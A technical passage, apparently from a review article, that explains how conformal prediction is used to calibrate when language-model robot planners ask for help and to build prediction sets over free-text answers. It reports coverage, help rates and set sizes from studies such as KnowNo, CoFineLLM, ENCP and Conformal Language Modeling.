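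The written description of the scene must be accurate too. In the sorting experiment, the software that recognised objects had trouble telling apart dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues avoided putting such items on the table together. In a real kitchen, a robot could find them together. If the software overlooked the plastic bowl, the description would mention only one bowl and the instruction would look clear. The robot might then put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking. Ren and colleagues hope to include recognition errors in the calibration in future work.

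Finally, the robot has to carry out the plan. The kitchen robot executed about 86% of its actions successfully, which explains most of the drop from 87% plan success to 76% task success. A user who requested 85% task success would have got 76%. To reach 85% with the same hardware, the planner would have to be right about 99% of the time, and it would ask for help far more often. The sorting arm failed only once in 50 trials, partly because Ren and colleagues put clear tape on some toys, such as the donut and the waffle, to help its suction gripper hold them.

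The calibration scenarios must also resemble the tasks the robot will face. Ren and colleagues met this condition in their experiments by sampling both from the same distributions. For a home, they envisage the robot collecting examples by interacting with the resident, who would state their true intentions. Labelling 400 examples took the researchers an hour and a half for one-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step ones. Few residents would want to repeat the labelling whenever their household changed.

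### From a set to a spoken question

The robot can ask a question in everyday language instead of giving the person a list of lettered options. If the set contains "put peanut butter in blue plate" and "put peanut butter in green plate", simple rules can turn it into "Do you like peanut butter or not?" (The prompt for the sorting task already lists peanut butter among the things the person likes, so this particular question should be unnecessary.) For the kitchen and two-armed robots, Ren and colleagues had the language model write the question from the prediction set.

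This last step has no guarantee. The model could leave the option the person wanted out of the question, even though the set contained it. The set can also lead to a strange question. Liang and colleagues describe a robot that has to bring a soda and whose set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple. If the person wanted the Coke, Ren and colleagues' measure would count this as a success, even though the robot would ask whether they meant the apple.

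Even so, a person can usually answer such questions easily, without knowing about probabilities or error levels. They gave the instruction, so they know which bowl they meant and can recognise it among the options. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot when a treaty was signed may not recognise the right year in a list of three.

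## Can a robot ask less often and keep the guarantee?

The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the model or the score, so researchers can change how a planner scores its options and keep the guarantee by calibrating again. If the new scores separate right actions from wrong ones more clearly, more prediction sets contain only one action, and the robot asks for help less often.

### Smaller sets and fewer questions

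A smaller average set reduces the number of questions only if more sets shrink to singletons, as the tuned version of PaLM-2L showed. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions, with five singletons and five sets of four options. The average set has 2.5 options, and the help rate is 50%. If a new scoring method cuts all five large sets to two options each, the average falls to 1.5, but the robot still asks five times. If it instead cuts only two of them, each to one option, the average falls only to 1.9, but the robot asks three times.

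When no set is empty, the two quantities are linked by

average set size = 1 + h × m,

where h is the help rate and m is the average number of surplus options in the sets that lead to a question. Cutting every large set from four options to two lowers m from 3 to 1, which makes each question easier to answer. Only a lower h means fewer questions.

*CoFineLLM* targets h by fine-tuning the language model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the right action. CoFineLLM adds a penalty that depends on δ, the probability an action needs to enter the prediction set. If the right action and at least one wrong action are both above δ, the penalty is the probability of the most likely wrong action minus δ. With δ = 0.2, a right action at 0.6 and a wrong one at 0.3, the penalty is 0.1, and training lowers the wrong action's probability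 until it drops out of the set. If the right action is below δ, the penalty is essentially zero, so training concentrates on getting the right action into the set before making the set smaller.

The probabilities change during training, so the software recalculates δ at intervals. After training, the planner goes through the usual calibration on fresh examples.

The experiments used Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, in a simulated grid world with six possible actions. Missions included "put the yellow ball next to the red key". The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with CoFineLLM on 400 test missions, averaged over three runs.

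| 1 − ε | Average set size, ordinary → CoFineLLM | Help rate per step | Missions without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.037 → 1.010 | 3.7% → 1.0% | 76.3% → 92.2% |
| 90% | 1.077 → 1.046 | 7.2% → 4.4% | 60.0% → 70.3% |
| 95% | 1.138 → 1.109 | 12.7% → 9.7% | 41.2% → 49.8% |
| 96% | 1.159 → 1.154 | 14.4% → 13.3% | 37.8% → 38.3% |

At the 95% level, the average set size fell by only 2.5%, while the help rate fell by almost a quarter. Almost every question already offered just two options, so there was little left to gain except by removing questions. The robot still asked at least once in half of the missions, because a mission has many steps. Coverage with CoFineLLM was at least 97% at all four levels, so the robot did not ask less by leaving correct answers out of its sets.

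The benefit nearly disappears at 96%, though, and most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, the model's sets contained all six actions, so the robot asked for help at every step. An earlier training method, designed for image classifiers, penalises set size, but it left the help rate at 100%. The model assigned such high probability to its wrong answers that small changes to its weights barely affected the penalty, so the penalty could not guide training.

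### Reasoning over past cases

Liang and colleagues change the model's prompt without changing its weights. They build a knowledge base of 400 past tasks. For each one, they tell the language model which options are valid and have it write an explanation. When a new instruction arrives, the software retrieves the three tasks with the most similar wording and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new task before it gives the letter probabilities, and calibration proceeds as in KnowNo. The guarantee holds only if the calibration tasks are different from those in the knowledge base. Otherwise a calibration task could retrieve its own solution, and its score would look too good.

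With GPT-4 Turbo and a target of 85%, this lowered the help rate from KnowNo's 77.5% to 63.0% on kitchen tasks with added safety hazards. The share of clear instructions that led to a question fell from 51.3% to 6.4%. The success rate was 87.5%, compared with 84.5% for KnowNo.

On 200 ordinary kitchen tasks, the help rate fell from 72.0% with KnowNo to 60.5% with the added reasoning, and both methods succeeded in 83.0% of cases. The published percentages imply that 63 of the instructions were clear and 137 were ambiguous. The added reasoning reduced unnecessary questions about clear instructions from 30 to 2 and increased necessary questions about ambiguous ones from 114 to 119.

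The robot did not become much safer to leave unsupervised. Liang and colleagues also measure overstepping, which means acting without asking when the choice is wrong or overconfident. On the ordinary tasks, the number of oversteps hardly changed, from 21 to 20. The overstep rate fell from 37.5% to 25.3% mainly because it is a share of the tasks in which the robot acted without asking, and those increased from 56 to 79.

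The same prompts worked better without conformal prediction. When the model simply listed the options it considered valid, success on the ordinary tasks was 99.5% and the help rate was 68.5%, which is exactly the share of ambiguous instructions. Part of the gap arises because calibrating at 85% sets a threshold that excludes about 15% of right options, even if the model could have recognised nearly all of them. A stricter target would keep more right options but cause more questions. Without conformal prediction there is no guarantee, so the user has to trust that new tasks will go as well as the test did. Liang and colleagues name the gap between the two versions as a limitation of their work.

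### Teams of robots

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* extends KnowNo to teams with S-ATLAS, a planner in which the robots choose their actions in turn. Each robot's language model receives the choices made so far and scores only that robot's possible actions. If each robot has 28 possible actions, the model scores 28 options at a time. The simplest alternative, treating the team as one robot that takes joint actions, would require scoring 784 options for two robots and almost 22,000 for three. Calibration works as in KnowNo's multi-step version, except that it uses the lowest probability across all robots as well as all steps.

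With two robots, a 90% target and Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta, S-ATLAS had a help rate of 8%, compared with 30% for joint planning. With the older Llama-2-7b, the rates were 29% and 88%. The two methods' rates may measure different things, because elsewhere the help rate for S-ATLAS is a share of individual robots' decisions, and two robots make two decisions per step. If that is also true here, up to 16% of steps could include a question with Llama-3-8b, which is still about half the rate for joint planning. This difference matters more in large teams. With GPT-3.5, the robots asked for help on about 4.4% of decisions at the 90% target. If ten robots asked at that rate and their decisions were independent, more than a third of the steps would include a question.

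In those tests, an uncertain robot immediately asked a person for help. S-ATLAS can have the robots choose again in a different order before asking. In one scenario, a water bottle was inside a closed fridge, and the first robot's set contained both "go to the water bottle" and "go to the fridge". When another robot chose first, its set contained only "go to the fridge". Trying one new order produced single-action sets in two of the five scenarios tested.

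The paper argues that reordering preserves the guarantee because the order of the robots also varies in the calibration missions. But the robots keep an order because it produced singletons, and a model also produces singletons when it is confidently wrong. For a single decision with one retry, the coverage of each attempt implies only that the failure rate is at most 2ε, since either prediction set could omit the correct action. Five scenarios are too few to tell whether reordering raises the failure rate in practice.

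*CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the messages between robots. The robots search a simulated home to answer questions such as whether the washing machine is on. A robot tells its partner about an object only if the language model's probability that the object is the partner's target, or is likely to be near it, passes a calibrated threshold. Two robots using this method answered 68% of questions correctly in half the time that a team without messages took to reach 65%. When the robots sent messages without the threshold, they did about as well as they did with no messages.

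This saves search time, but no person answers questions in the system, so it has no help rate to compare. Its threshold also serves a different purpose from KnowNo's. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, an object passes as a likely target if its probability reaches the 0.6 quantile of the calibration probabilities. Only about the top 40% of similar cases would pass, whereas a prediction set with ε = 0.1 keeps 90% of right answers. A strict filter is reasonable for suppressing misleading messages, but it doesn't provide high coverage.

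### Following a route

On long routes, restoring the guarantee can make the sets larger. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) studies software agents that follow written directions through photographed buildings. At each viewpoint, the agent moves to another viewpoint or stops. A common shortcut is to treat each step as a separate calibration case, even though the steps depend on one another. With the DUET navigation model and ε = 0.1, this shortcut covered only 85.4% of steps in new buildings, and the average set held 2.6 actions.

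ENCP gives each route a single score, the largest along its steps, much as KnowNo uses the lowest probability in a task. Before taking the largest, it divides each step's score by 2 − p_max, where p_max is the probability of the model's favourite action. With the simple score, an action of probability p then enters the set if

1 − p ≤ q(2 − p_max),

where q is the calibrated threshold. If q is 0.5 and the favourite has a probability of 0.9, another action would need at least 0.45 to enter, so the set is a singleton. If the favourite has only 0.4, actions with 0.2 or more enter. Step coverage for DUET rose to 96.5%, but the average set grew to 6.7 actions.

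Feliren and colleagues limit the questions by letting the agent ask only when a set exceeds a chosen size. DUET completed 71.2% of routes without help. Asking about every set with more than one action raised this to 98.8%, with a help rate of 68.7%. Asking only about sets of more than eight actions raised it to 91.1%, with a help rate of 32.3%.

That is a useful saving, but coverage no longer ensures success. When a set has two to eight actions, the agent takes the one it ranks highest, which may be wrong even if the set contains the right action. The 91.1% is therefore a test result and is not guaranteed. Feliren and colleagues also compared the size limits on the same routes they used to measure success, so they recommend choosing the limit on separate data.

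### New places

ENCP provides the clearest evidence of what happens when a robot operates in conditions that differ from those used for calibration. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, coverage of whole routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. When Feliren and colleagues calibrated in buildings used to train the navigation models and tested in new ones, whole-route coverage stayed above the target for only one of six combinations of model and dataset. The average share of steps covered stayed above its target, but this is a much weaker result. If each step independently has a 96.5% chance of being covered, a ten-step route has only a 70% chance of being covered from start to finish.

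The planners that work from text did better, but their tests were easier. CoFineLLM had 98.1% coverage on 80 missions with unfamiliar objects, against a target of 95%. Its help rate was 6.0%, lower than in the original environment, which suggests the new missions were not harder. They used the same four types of task on a smaller grid. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 new kitchen scenes with a target of 85%. It succeeded in 85% of them with GPT-4 and 80% with GPT-3.5, though the GPT-3.5 shortfall could be chance in a sample of this size. The team reports results for its own method on these scenes only for the version without a guarantee, not the calibrated one.

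### Faulty perception and wrong answers

ENCP calibrates models that work directly from images. If a model misreads a doorway and gives the right action a low probability, that error raises the calibration score and enlarges later sets. The text-based planners' calibration does not account for such perception errors. S-ATLAS assumes that the robots know every object's location and carry out every action without error. In CoFineLLM's main tests, the simulator supplies an accurate description of the scene, and Liang and colleagues' planner also starts from a written description. CommCP uses one model to name the objects in the camera image and another to judge whether they are relevant, but it calibrates only the second model's probabilities.

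These experiments measured help rates without human participants answering the robot, and none measured what happens when people answer wrongly. The proof for S-ATLAS explicitly assumes that users help faithfully and, as in KnowNo, choose the highest-scoring action when several would work. The helper in ENCP is a simulator with access to the destination and the whole map. CoFineLLM's planner and Liang and colleagues' success measure both assume that the person picks the right option whenever the set contains it.

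Asking less often would also limit the failures caused by wrong answers. If a task involves k questions and a person gets each one wrong with probability e, the success rate can fall below coverage by as much as k × e. Halving the number of questions halves this maximum drop.

The options a robot offers when it asks for help also matter. On Liang and colleagues' safety-critical tasks, 64% of KnowNo's prediction sets with GPT-4 contained an unsafe option. The robot asked for help in 78% of these tasks, so it would often have offered the person an unsafe option alongside a safe one.

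## How can free text be put into a prediction set?

KnowNo and its successors score a handful of possible actions, but a chatbot's answer can be any text. Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so it could write about 10⁵⁴ different texts of ten tokens. Conformal prediction has to score every candidate, and no computer could score that many.

A second difficulty is that calibration needs a known right answer for each case, but free text can express the same right answer in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The French capital is Paris". Text worded much like a right answer can also be false, since replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" makes any of these answers wrong.

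To put free text into a prediction set, researchers give the model a short list of options, build a separate set for each token, or sample complete answers and build the set from the samples.

### Multiple choice

Kumar and colleagues applied conformal prediction to multiple-choice questions in 2023. The ordinary procedure works directly in this case because a program can go through all the options, as Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues note in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025).

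Unlike exam questions, questions to a chatbot don't come with options. Listing four possible dates for a treaty, with the right one among them, would already be much of the work of answering. The model could write the options itself, as KnowNo's planner does, but the right answer may be missing. KnowNo's fifth option covers this case only because the person instructing the robot knows what they want, whereas the person asking about the treaty doesn't know the date.

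### Sets of next tokens

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so choosing the next token is a classification problem with very many options. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, is a common way of generating text that already builds a set of these options. It collects the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, often 0.9, and draws the next token at random from that set.

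In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) checked whether such sets contain the actual next token as often as p suggests. They ran OPT, a family of open language models from Meta, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. At p = 0.9, the sets contained the next token less than 90% of the time. The models were most overconfident when they put nearly all their probability on a few tokens, and larger models were slightly worse than smaller ones.

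To correct this, Ravfogel and colleagues calibrate with the score that adds up probabilities from the most likely answer down to the right one. They divide the calibration tokens into ten equal bands by entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, and compute a threshold for each band. Generation uses the threshold for the current band in place of p. The correction hardly affected text quality. One automatic measure rose from 0.920 to 0.933, and another fell from 0.843 to 0.840.

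Successive words in a sentence are not exchangeable, so the usual proof doesn't apply. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the calibration with only one token from each sentence and got similar thresholds, which suggests that the dependence did little harm in this case. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, change the calibration instead. For each new token, their software looks up the 100 calibration cases in which the model's internal state was most similar, and gives the closest cases the most weight in the threshold. The guarantee becomes

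coverage ≥ 1 − ε − Σ wᵢdᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of calibration case i and dᵢ is the distance between its distribution and that of the new case. Nobody can observe these distances, so the size of the loss is unknown. Choosing the weights by looking at the data also departs from the assumptions of the original proof.

In tests on translation from German and Japanese into English, these sets contained the right token 83% to 91% of the time and held 16% to 38% of the vocabulary. The entropy-band method of Ravfogel and colleagues covered more than 99% in the same tests, but only by keeping at least 94% of the vocabulary. With OPT, the smallest nearest-neighbour sets held 15% of the vocabulary, or more than 7,000 tokens.

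*Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) reports that, at a 90% coverage target, the average set for Gemma-2B shrank from 847 tokens with a standard method to 4.3 after they removed tokens the model almost never uses and sharpened the remaining probabilities. The result is doubtful because two of their calibrated variants covered only 72% and 76% of cases, which should almost never happen if the calibration is sound.

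Their example for "The capital of France is" shows that even a small set of tokens doesn't determine the answer. The set contains "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". All four can begin a true continuation, but "located" can also lead to "located in Belgium". Even when the set contains the right token, the model may draw another one from it or make an error later in the text.

Coverage also has a narrow meaning here, because Ulmer and colleagues can measure it only by giving the model the correct preceding text and checking whether the set contains the next token. When a model writes freely, it continues from its own text, and after a mistake there may be no correct next token for the set to contain.

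Even when the model is given the correct preceding words, errors accumulate. If each set contains the correct token 90% of the time and misses are independent, all the sets in a 20-token sentence contain the correct token only 12% of the time. A single threshold for the whole sentence, like KnowNo's for multi-step tasks, could restore 90% coverage. But the prediction set would then contain every sentence that can be built from the token sets. With four tokens at each of ten steps, that is more than a million sentences, many of them false.

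Token sets make more sense when a person checks every word. Ulmer and colleagues compare their test to a tool that suggests the next word to a translator, who has the original text and can reject a bad suggestion.

### Sampling whole answers

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build prediction sets from complete answers. Their software draws answers from the model one at a time and stops when the set is likely enough to contain an admissible one, meaning an answer that a stated test accepts as good enough. For each prompt, it follows these steps:

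1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard the answer if its quality score is below a threshold λ₂.
3. Discard it if its similarity to any answer already in the set is above a threshold λ₁.
4. Otherwise, add it to the set and compute a confidence score for the whole set.
5. Stop if this score has reached a third threshold, λ₃. If not, sample again, up to a limit of 20 samples.

The quality score is the probability the model gave to the answer, adjusted for length. Quach and colleagues measure similarity with ROUGE-L, which compares two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. They try several confidence scores for the set, including the number of samples, the highest quality score in the set and the sum of the quality scores.

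Suppose that samples are independent and each has the same known chance p of being admissible. To keep the chance that they all fail at or below ε, the smallest number of samples needed is ln ε / ln(1 − p), rounded up. With p = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, this gives seven samples, which all fail with a probability of about 8%. In practice p is unknown and varies between questions, so the thresholds have to come from calibration.

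### Calibrating three thresholds together

Ordinary calibration sorts a single list of scores, which doesn't work for three thresholds that affect one another. For example, a stricter quality threshold may discard the only admissible answer, while a higher stopping threshold gives the model more chances to produce another. Quach and colleagues instead use Learn Then Test (Angelopoulos, Bates and others, 2021), which applies a statistical test to many combinations of thresholds and accepts only those that pass.

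The test starts from the assumption that a combination is bad, meaning that it fails on more than a share ε of all prompts. A failure is a set with no admissible answer. The software runs the combination on n calibration prompts, counts the failures, and computes

p-value = P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ number of failures).

The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of failures if the true failure rate were exactly ε. With 100 prompts and ε = 0.3, it is about 0.048 for 22 failures and 0.076 for 23. If the p-value can be at most 5%, a combination passes only with 22 or fewer failures, even though the target allows a failure rate of 30%.

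Testing many combinations in this way would let some bad ones pass by luck. Of 1,000 combinations with a true failure rate just above 30%, nearly 50 could pass on average. To prevent this, Quach and colleagues first use part of the calibration data to find the combinations that offer the best trade-offs between failure rate and efficiency. They rank these from most to least likely to pass, test them in that order on the remaining data, and stop at the first one that doesn't pass. A bad combination can then pass only if the first bad one in the ranking does, which has a probability of at most 5%.

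The method chooses the accepted combination that minimizes half the average set size plus half the average share of samples drawn after the first admissible answer.

The resulting guarantee is

P( P(the set contains an admissible answer | calibration data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is the coverage on new prompts for one particular calibration set, and δ is the chance that this coverage falls short of the target. Quach and colleagues set δ to 0.05. Ren and colleagues sought the same kind of guarantee for KnowNo, with 99% confidence. The coverage is still an average over prompts, and it requires only that a set contain at least one admissible answer, so every other member may be wrong. If no combination passes the test, the method gives no sets.

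The proof requires the prompts to be independent draws from one distribution. Quach and colleagues point out that this excludes conversations, in which each prompt depends on earlier ones. So calibration on separate questions doesn't support a guarantee for follow-up questions.

### Three tasks and two runs

Quach and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with Meta's LLaMA-13B, on news summaries with Google's T5-XL, and on chest X-ray reports with a small image-to-text model. They repeated each test with 100 random splits of the data, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target.

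On the trivia questions, the sets were less than half as large, averaged over the error levels tested, when sampling stopped based on the sum or the maximum of the quality scores as when every question got the same number of samples. For summaries and X-ray reports, drawing a fixed number of samples produced sets of competitive size, but using the maximum score wasted fewer samples after an admissible answer had appeared.

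Two of their published X-ray examples show how sampling proceeds. Calibration gave thresholds of 0.737 for similarity, 2.47 × 10⁻¹⁰ for quality and 2.82 × 10⁻⁴ for stopping. The set's confidence score is the sum of the quality scores. The table gives these scores in hundred-thousandths, so sampling stops when the sum reaches 28.2.

| Sample | First X-ray: score | Total | Admissible? | Second X-ray: score | Total | Admissible? |
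|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | No | 1.96 | 1.96 | No |
| 2 | 1.98 | 3.43 | No | 0.01 | 1.97 | No |
| 3 | 536 | 539 | Yes | 0.02 | 1.99 | No |
| 4 | – | – | – | 23.5 | 25.5 | No |
| 5 | – | – | – | 46.9 | 72.4 | No |

All eight reports passed the quality and similarity checks. For the first X-ray, the third report took the total far above 28.2, so the set contains three reports, one of them admissible. For the second, the total was still just below the threshold after four reports. The fifth ended the sampling, and the set contains five inadmissible reports. The guarantee allows for such failures, but a doctor would see nothing in the second set to indicate that it is a failure.

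The quality scores can also mislead someone choosing an answer from the set. In one of the news examples, an article about hormone therapy for prostate cancer, the prediction set contains an admissible summary with a score of 0.511 and an inadmissible one with a score of 0.910.

### Who decides what is admissible?

For the X-ray reports, the test uses CheXbert, a program that labels a report for 14 conditions. A generated report is admissible if all 14 labels match those of the radiologist's report. In the first example above, the radiologist described probable scarring at the top of both lungs and at the base of the left one. The admissible report mentions scarring only at the top of the right lung. It passed because CheXbert's labels don't record the side. Quach and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

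The guarantee covers only what the test measures. For X-rays, the guarantee is that at least one report in the set agrees with the radiologist's on 14 labels, but that report could still be wrong in other ways. For summaries, an acceptable answer needs a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.35 against a human summary. A summary could pass by sharing many words with the human one and still get a name or a number wrong.

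The trivia test is stricter. An answer must exactly match a listed answer, ignoring articles, capitalization and punctuation, so a correct answer with an extra word would fail. Quach and colleagues prove that rejecting correct answers in this way doesn't break the guarantee. If the calibration test never accepts an answer that an ideal judge would reject, the sets also contain, at the promised rate, an answer the ideal judge would accept. However, the software may draw more samples than necessary.

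They consider users the most reliable judges, though collecting their judgments is expensive. For computer code, Shahrokhi and colleagues accept a program if it passes all its test cases, which is objective but depends on how thorough the test cases are. In all these experiments, researchers chose the test for an acceptable answer, so a person who receives the set would need to know that test to understand the guarantee.

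### The coverage ceiling

A set made from samples can't contain a right answer that the model never produced. Shahrokhi and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved about 85% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, at least once in 25 attempts. A set that kept all 25 answers would therefore cover about 85% of the problems, less than the 90% that ε = 0.1 requires. The highest possible coverage depends on the model, the questions, the number of samples and the admission test.

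*Conformal Language Modeling* stays below even this ceiling. On the same problems, it found no valid thresholds for error levels below 0.2, and it found them in every trial only at 0.25 and above. Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute the gap to the method's filters, which sometimes discard correct answers. The statistical test also requires a margin, as in the example where at most 22 of 100 prompts could fail. On DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, the method found no valid thresholds at any error level from 0.1 to 0.5.

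Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but with diminishing returns. If a model answers a question correctly in 5% of its attempts, the chance that every sample is wrong is 36% with 20 samples and 13% with 40. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the same doubling only lowers that chance from 98% to 96%. Extra samples therefore help mostly with questions the model already answers correctly some of the time.

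### Finding the lowest reachable error level

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, first estimate the highest coverage they can guarantee. They sample 20 answers for each of n calibration questions, count the questions for which no sampled answer is admissible, and divide that count by n + 1. They call the result the minimum risk level. With 300 such questions out of 2,000, it is 300/2,001, or just under 15%.

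They then calibrate a single threshold on a reliability score, which combines the model's probabilities with the agreement among the samples. The threshold is the strictest one for which (failures + 1)/(n + 1) is at most ε. The extra 1 again accounts for the new case. In the example, a threshold exists only if ε is at least 301/2,001, slightly more than the minimum risk level.

They tested five open models, from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen3-14B, on six sets of questions, including some on medicine and finance. Coverage generally fell short of the target when ε was below the minimum and met it when ε was above. The ceiling was also usually higher than the accuracy of the model's most likely answer, so for some questions the set contained a right answer even though the most likely answer was wrong.

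Li and colleagues count an answer as admissible if another program rates its similarity to the reference answer above a cut-off. When they raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.7, the lowest error level they could reach also rose. A developer could therefore advertise a higher coverage rate by choosing a more lenient test, without improving the answers.

This approach rules out coverage guarantees that can't be met, but it does not raise the highest achievable coverage. A user who needs 90% coverage in the 15% example still can't get it. The calibrated sets are somewhat shorter, though, especially after the software merges answers that differ only in wording.

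### Predicting how many samples a question needs

Shahrokhi and colleagues turn the problem into predicting K, the number of samples needed to get the first admissible answer. They record K for each calibration question, setting it to 26 if 25 samples produce no admissible answer. A separate predictor uses only the question to estimate p, the probability that each sample is admissible. The formula ln ε / ln(1 − p) then gives a first guess at the number of samples needed.

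The nonconformity score is the amount by which K exceeds the first guess, or zero if the guess was high enough. The software adds the usual threshold on these scores to every new guess as a safety margin. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the margin is four samples. If a question has an estimated success rate of 0.3, the first guess is seven, so the software draws 11 samples and puts all the distinct answers in the set. If the estimated rate is 0.1, the first guess is 22 and the total is 26, which exceeds the limit of 25, so the software gives no set for that question.

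*Conformal Language Modeling* either finds thresholds for all questions or gives no sets, while this method can decline just the questions that look hard. This method also fixes the number of samples in advance, so the model can generate them all at once. But it doesn't check the answers, so it can't remove obviously poor ones.

The method's coverage figure includes questions the software declines to answer, because the prediction set then formally contains every possible text. This is how the method can meet a 90% target despite an 85% ceiling. At an error level of about 0.1, the better version gave a usable set with a correct answer for at least 45% of questions on TriviaQA and two mathematics collections. If the true figure were 45%, refusals would have to make up another 45 percentage points to reach 90%.

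When ε was 0.3 or more and refusals were close to zero, the sets were about as large as the best ones from *Conformal Language Modeling*. The number of refusals and the size of the sets both depend on the predictor. On MBPP, a collection of programming problems, the more elaborate predictor had only 150 training examples and lost its advantage over a simpler one.

### Detecting that the right answer is missing

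*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) trains a classifier to predict from the question whether the samples will include the right answer. Calibration uses only the questions for which the classifier predicts yes. If that prediction is wrong for a share ρ of these questions, coverage within the selected group lies between 1 − ε − ρ and 1 − ρ. For example, coverage is between 70% and 80% when ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2.

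In tests with five models and six sets of questions, average coverage was 74% within the selected groups and 65% over all questions. The difference comes from leaving out questions that look hard, so it doesn't help the people who asked those questions. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about particular people and things, coverage rose by about 20 percentage points but was still below the target in 19 of 20 evaluations.

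Noorani and colleagues, as Azizi describes their work, take another approach. They first sample answers from the model and then estimate the total probability of the answers that have not yet appeared. The classic Good–Turing estimate does this by dividing the number of answers that appeared exactly once by the number of samples. If five of 50 samples are answers that appeared only once, the chance that the next sample will be a new answer is about 10%.

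The Good–Turing estimate is useful for deciding whether to keep sampling, but it doesn't show whether the right answer is missing. If a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, no answer has appeared only once, so the estimate is zero. Azizi compared it with a detector trained to recognise missing answers. The table shows how often each one added a warning that the right answer might be missing, and how often the warning was correct.

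| Signal | Ranking accuracy (0.5 is chance) | Questions with a warning | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 0.780 | 45.9% | 56.9% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.550 | 87.8% | 37.1% |

If a correct warning counts as coverage, the trained detector reaches 92.4% and the Good–Turing rule 98.9%, both above the 90% target. The Good–Turing rule scores higher because it warns about almost everything. Even with the trained detector, more than four in ten warnings were false alarms, meaning the right answer was among the samples.

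### Set sizes and coverage in recent models

In Azizi's main experiments, recent small models each wrote five rewordings or clarifications of a question and then gave ten short answers to each. Software grouped the 50 answers by meaning, so the set size is the number of different meanings. The target was 90% coverage, and calibration used all the questions, including those for which none of the sampled answers was right. Each percentage is based on 60 to about 150 test questions.

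| Questions | Qwen3-8B: coverage, set size | Ministral-3-8B: coverage, set size | Gemma-4-E4B: coverage, set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.1%, 1.82 | 81.1%, 2.27 | 67.8%, 1.74 |
| OpenNQ | 70.0%, 1.20 | 73.3%, 1.61 | 55.6%, 1.51 |
| AmbigQA | 66.7%, 1.30 | 73.3%, 3.90 | 63.3%, 2.17 |
| AmbigInst | 93.5%, 1.00 | 85.9%, 2.32 | 93.5%, 1.96 |
| PopQA | 53.3%, 1.74 | 48.7%, 3.57 | 37.3%, 1.94 |
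| SimpleQA | 36.7%, 1.77 | 34.0%, 2.31 | 20.7%, 1.66 |

Coverage reached the target in only two of the 18 cases. In 16 of the 18, it equalled the ceiling, so the sets contained the right answer whenever the model had produced it. No other threshold could have raised coverage in those 16 cases.

The sets are small even when the models' answers are mostly wrong. On SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions, Gemma's sets held fewer than two meanings on average but included the right one for only about one question in five, because the model mostly repeated the same wrong answers. When many calibration questions have no correct answer among their samples, the threshold becomes very lenient, and the set size mainly reflects how many different answers the model gave.

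A stronger model can raise the share of questions with a right answer among the 50 samples, though size alone didn't raise it much in these tests. The share rose from 61.1% with Qwen3-8B to 66.0% with Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large. On SimpleQA, it was still only 36.6%.

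## What should a person do with a set of several answers?

Even when a prediction set contains the right answer, the person using it still has to decide what to do. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto object that people find sets of generated text hard to interpret and act on. Their own method attaches the guarantee to a single text. The problem also exists outside language generation. Hullman and colleagues, who analyse predictions as information for choosing an action, find that the best use of a prediction set is undefined because the set doesn't rank its members.

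Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that someone who wants the best average outcome can treat calibrated probabilities as true and choose the action with the highest expected value. No other way of turning those probabilities into actions does better on average. Someone with the same goal who receives only a prediction set has no such rule to follow.

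### Two patients with the same set

Hullman and colleagues consider a doctor whose diagnostic model returns the set {psoriasis, melanoma} for a patch of skin. Psoriasis is a common and usually manageable skin disease, while melanoma is a cancer that can kill. Suppose the doctor can refer the patient to a specialist, which costs 1 whatever the disease is, or prescribe treatment at home, which costs 0 for psoriasis and 20 for melanoma. (These costs are invented.)

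If one patient's chance of melanoma is 3%, home treatment has an expected loss of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than the loss of 1 from a referral. If another patient's chance is 20%, the expected loss is 4, and the doctor should refer. The two options are equal at 5%. A model that keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 2% returns the same two diagnoses for both patients, so the doctor can't tell from the set which patient to refer.

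A different cut-off would sometimes help. With the 18% cut-off from the first worked example, the low-risk patient's set contains only psoriasis and the high-risk patient's set contains both diseases. But a patient with a 15% chance of melanoma would also get a set with only psoriasis, and treating that patient at home has an expected cost of 3. Only a 5% cut-off would make the sets match the doctor's best decision for every patient, and ordinary calibration does not use the costs to choose the cut-off.

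### Four strategies

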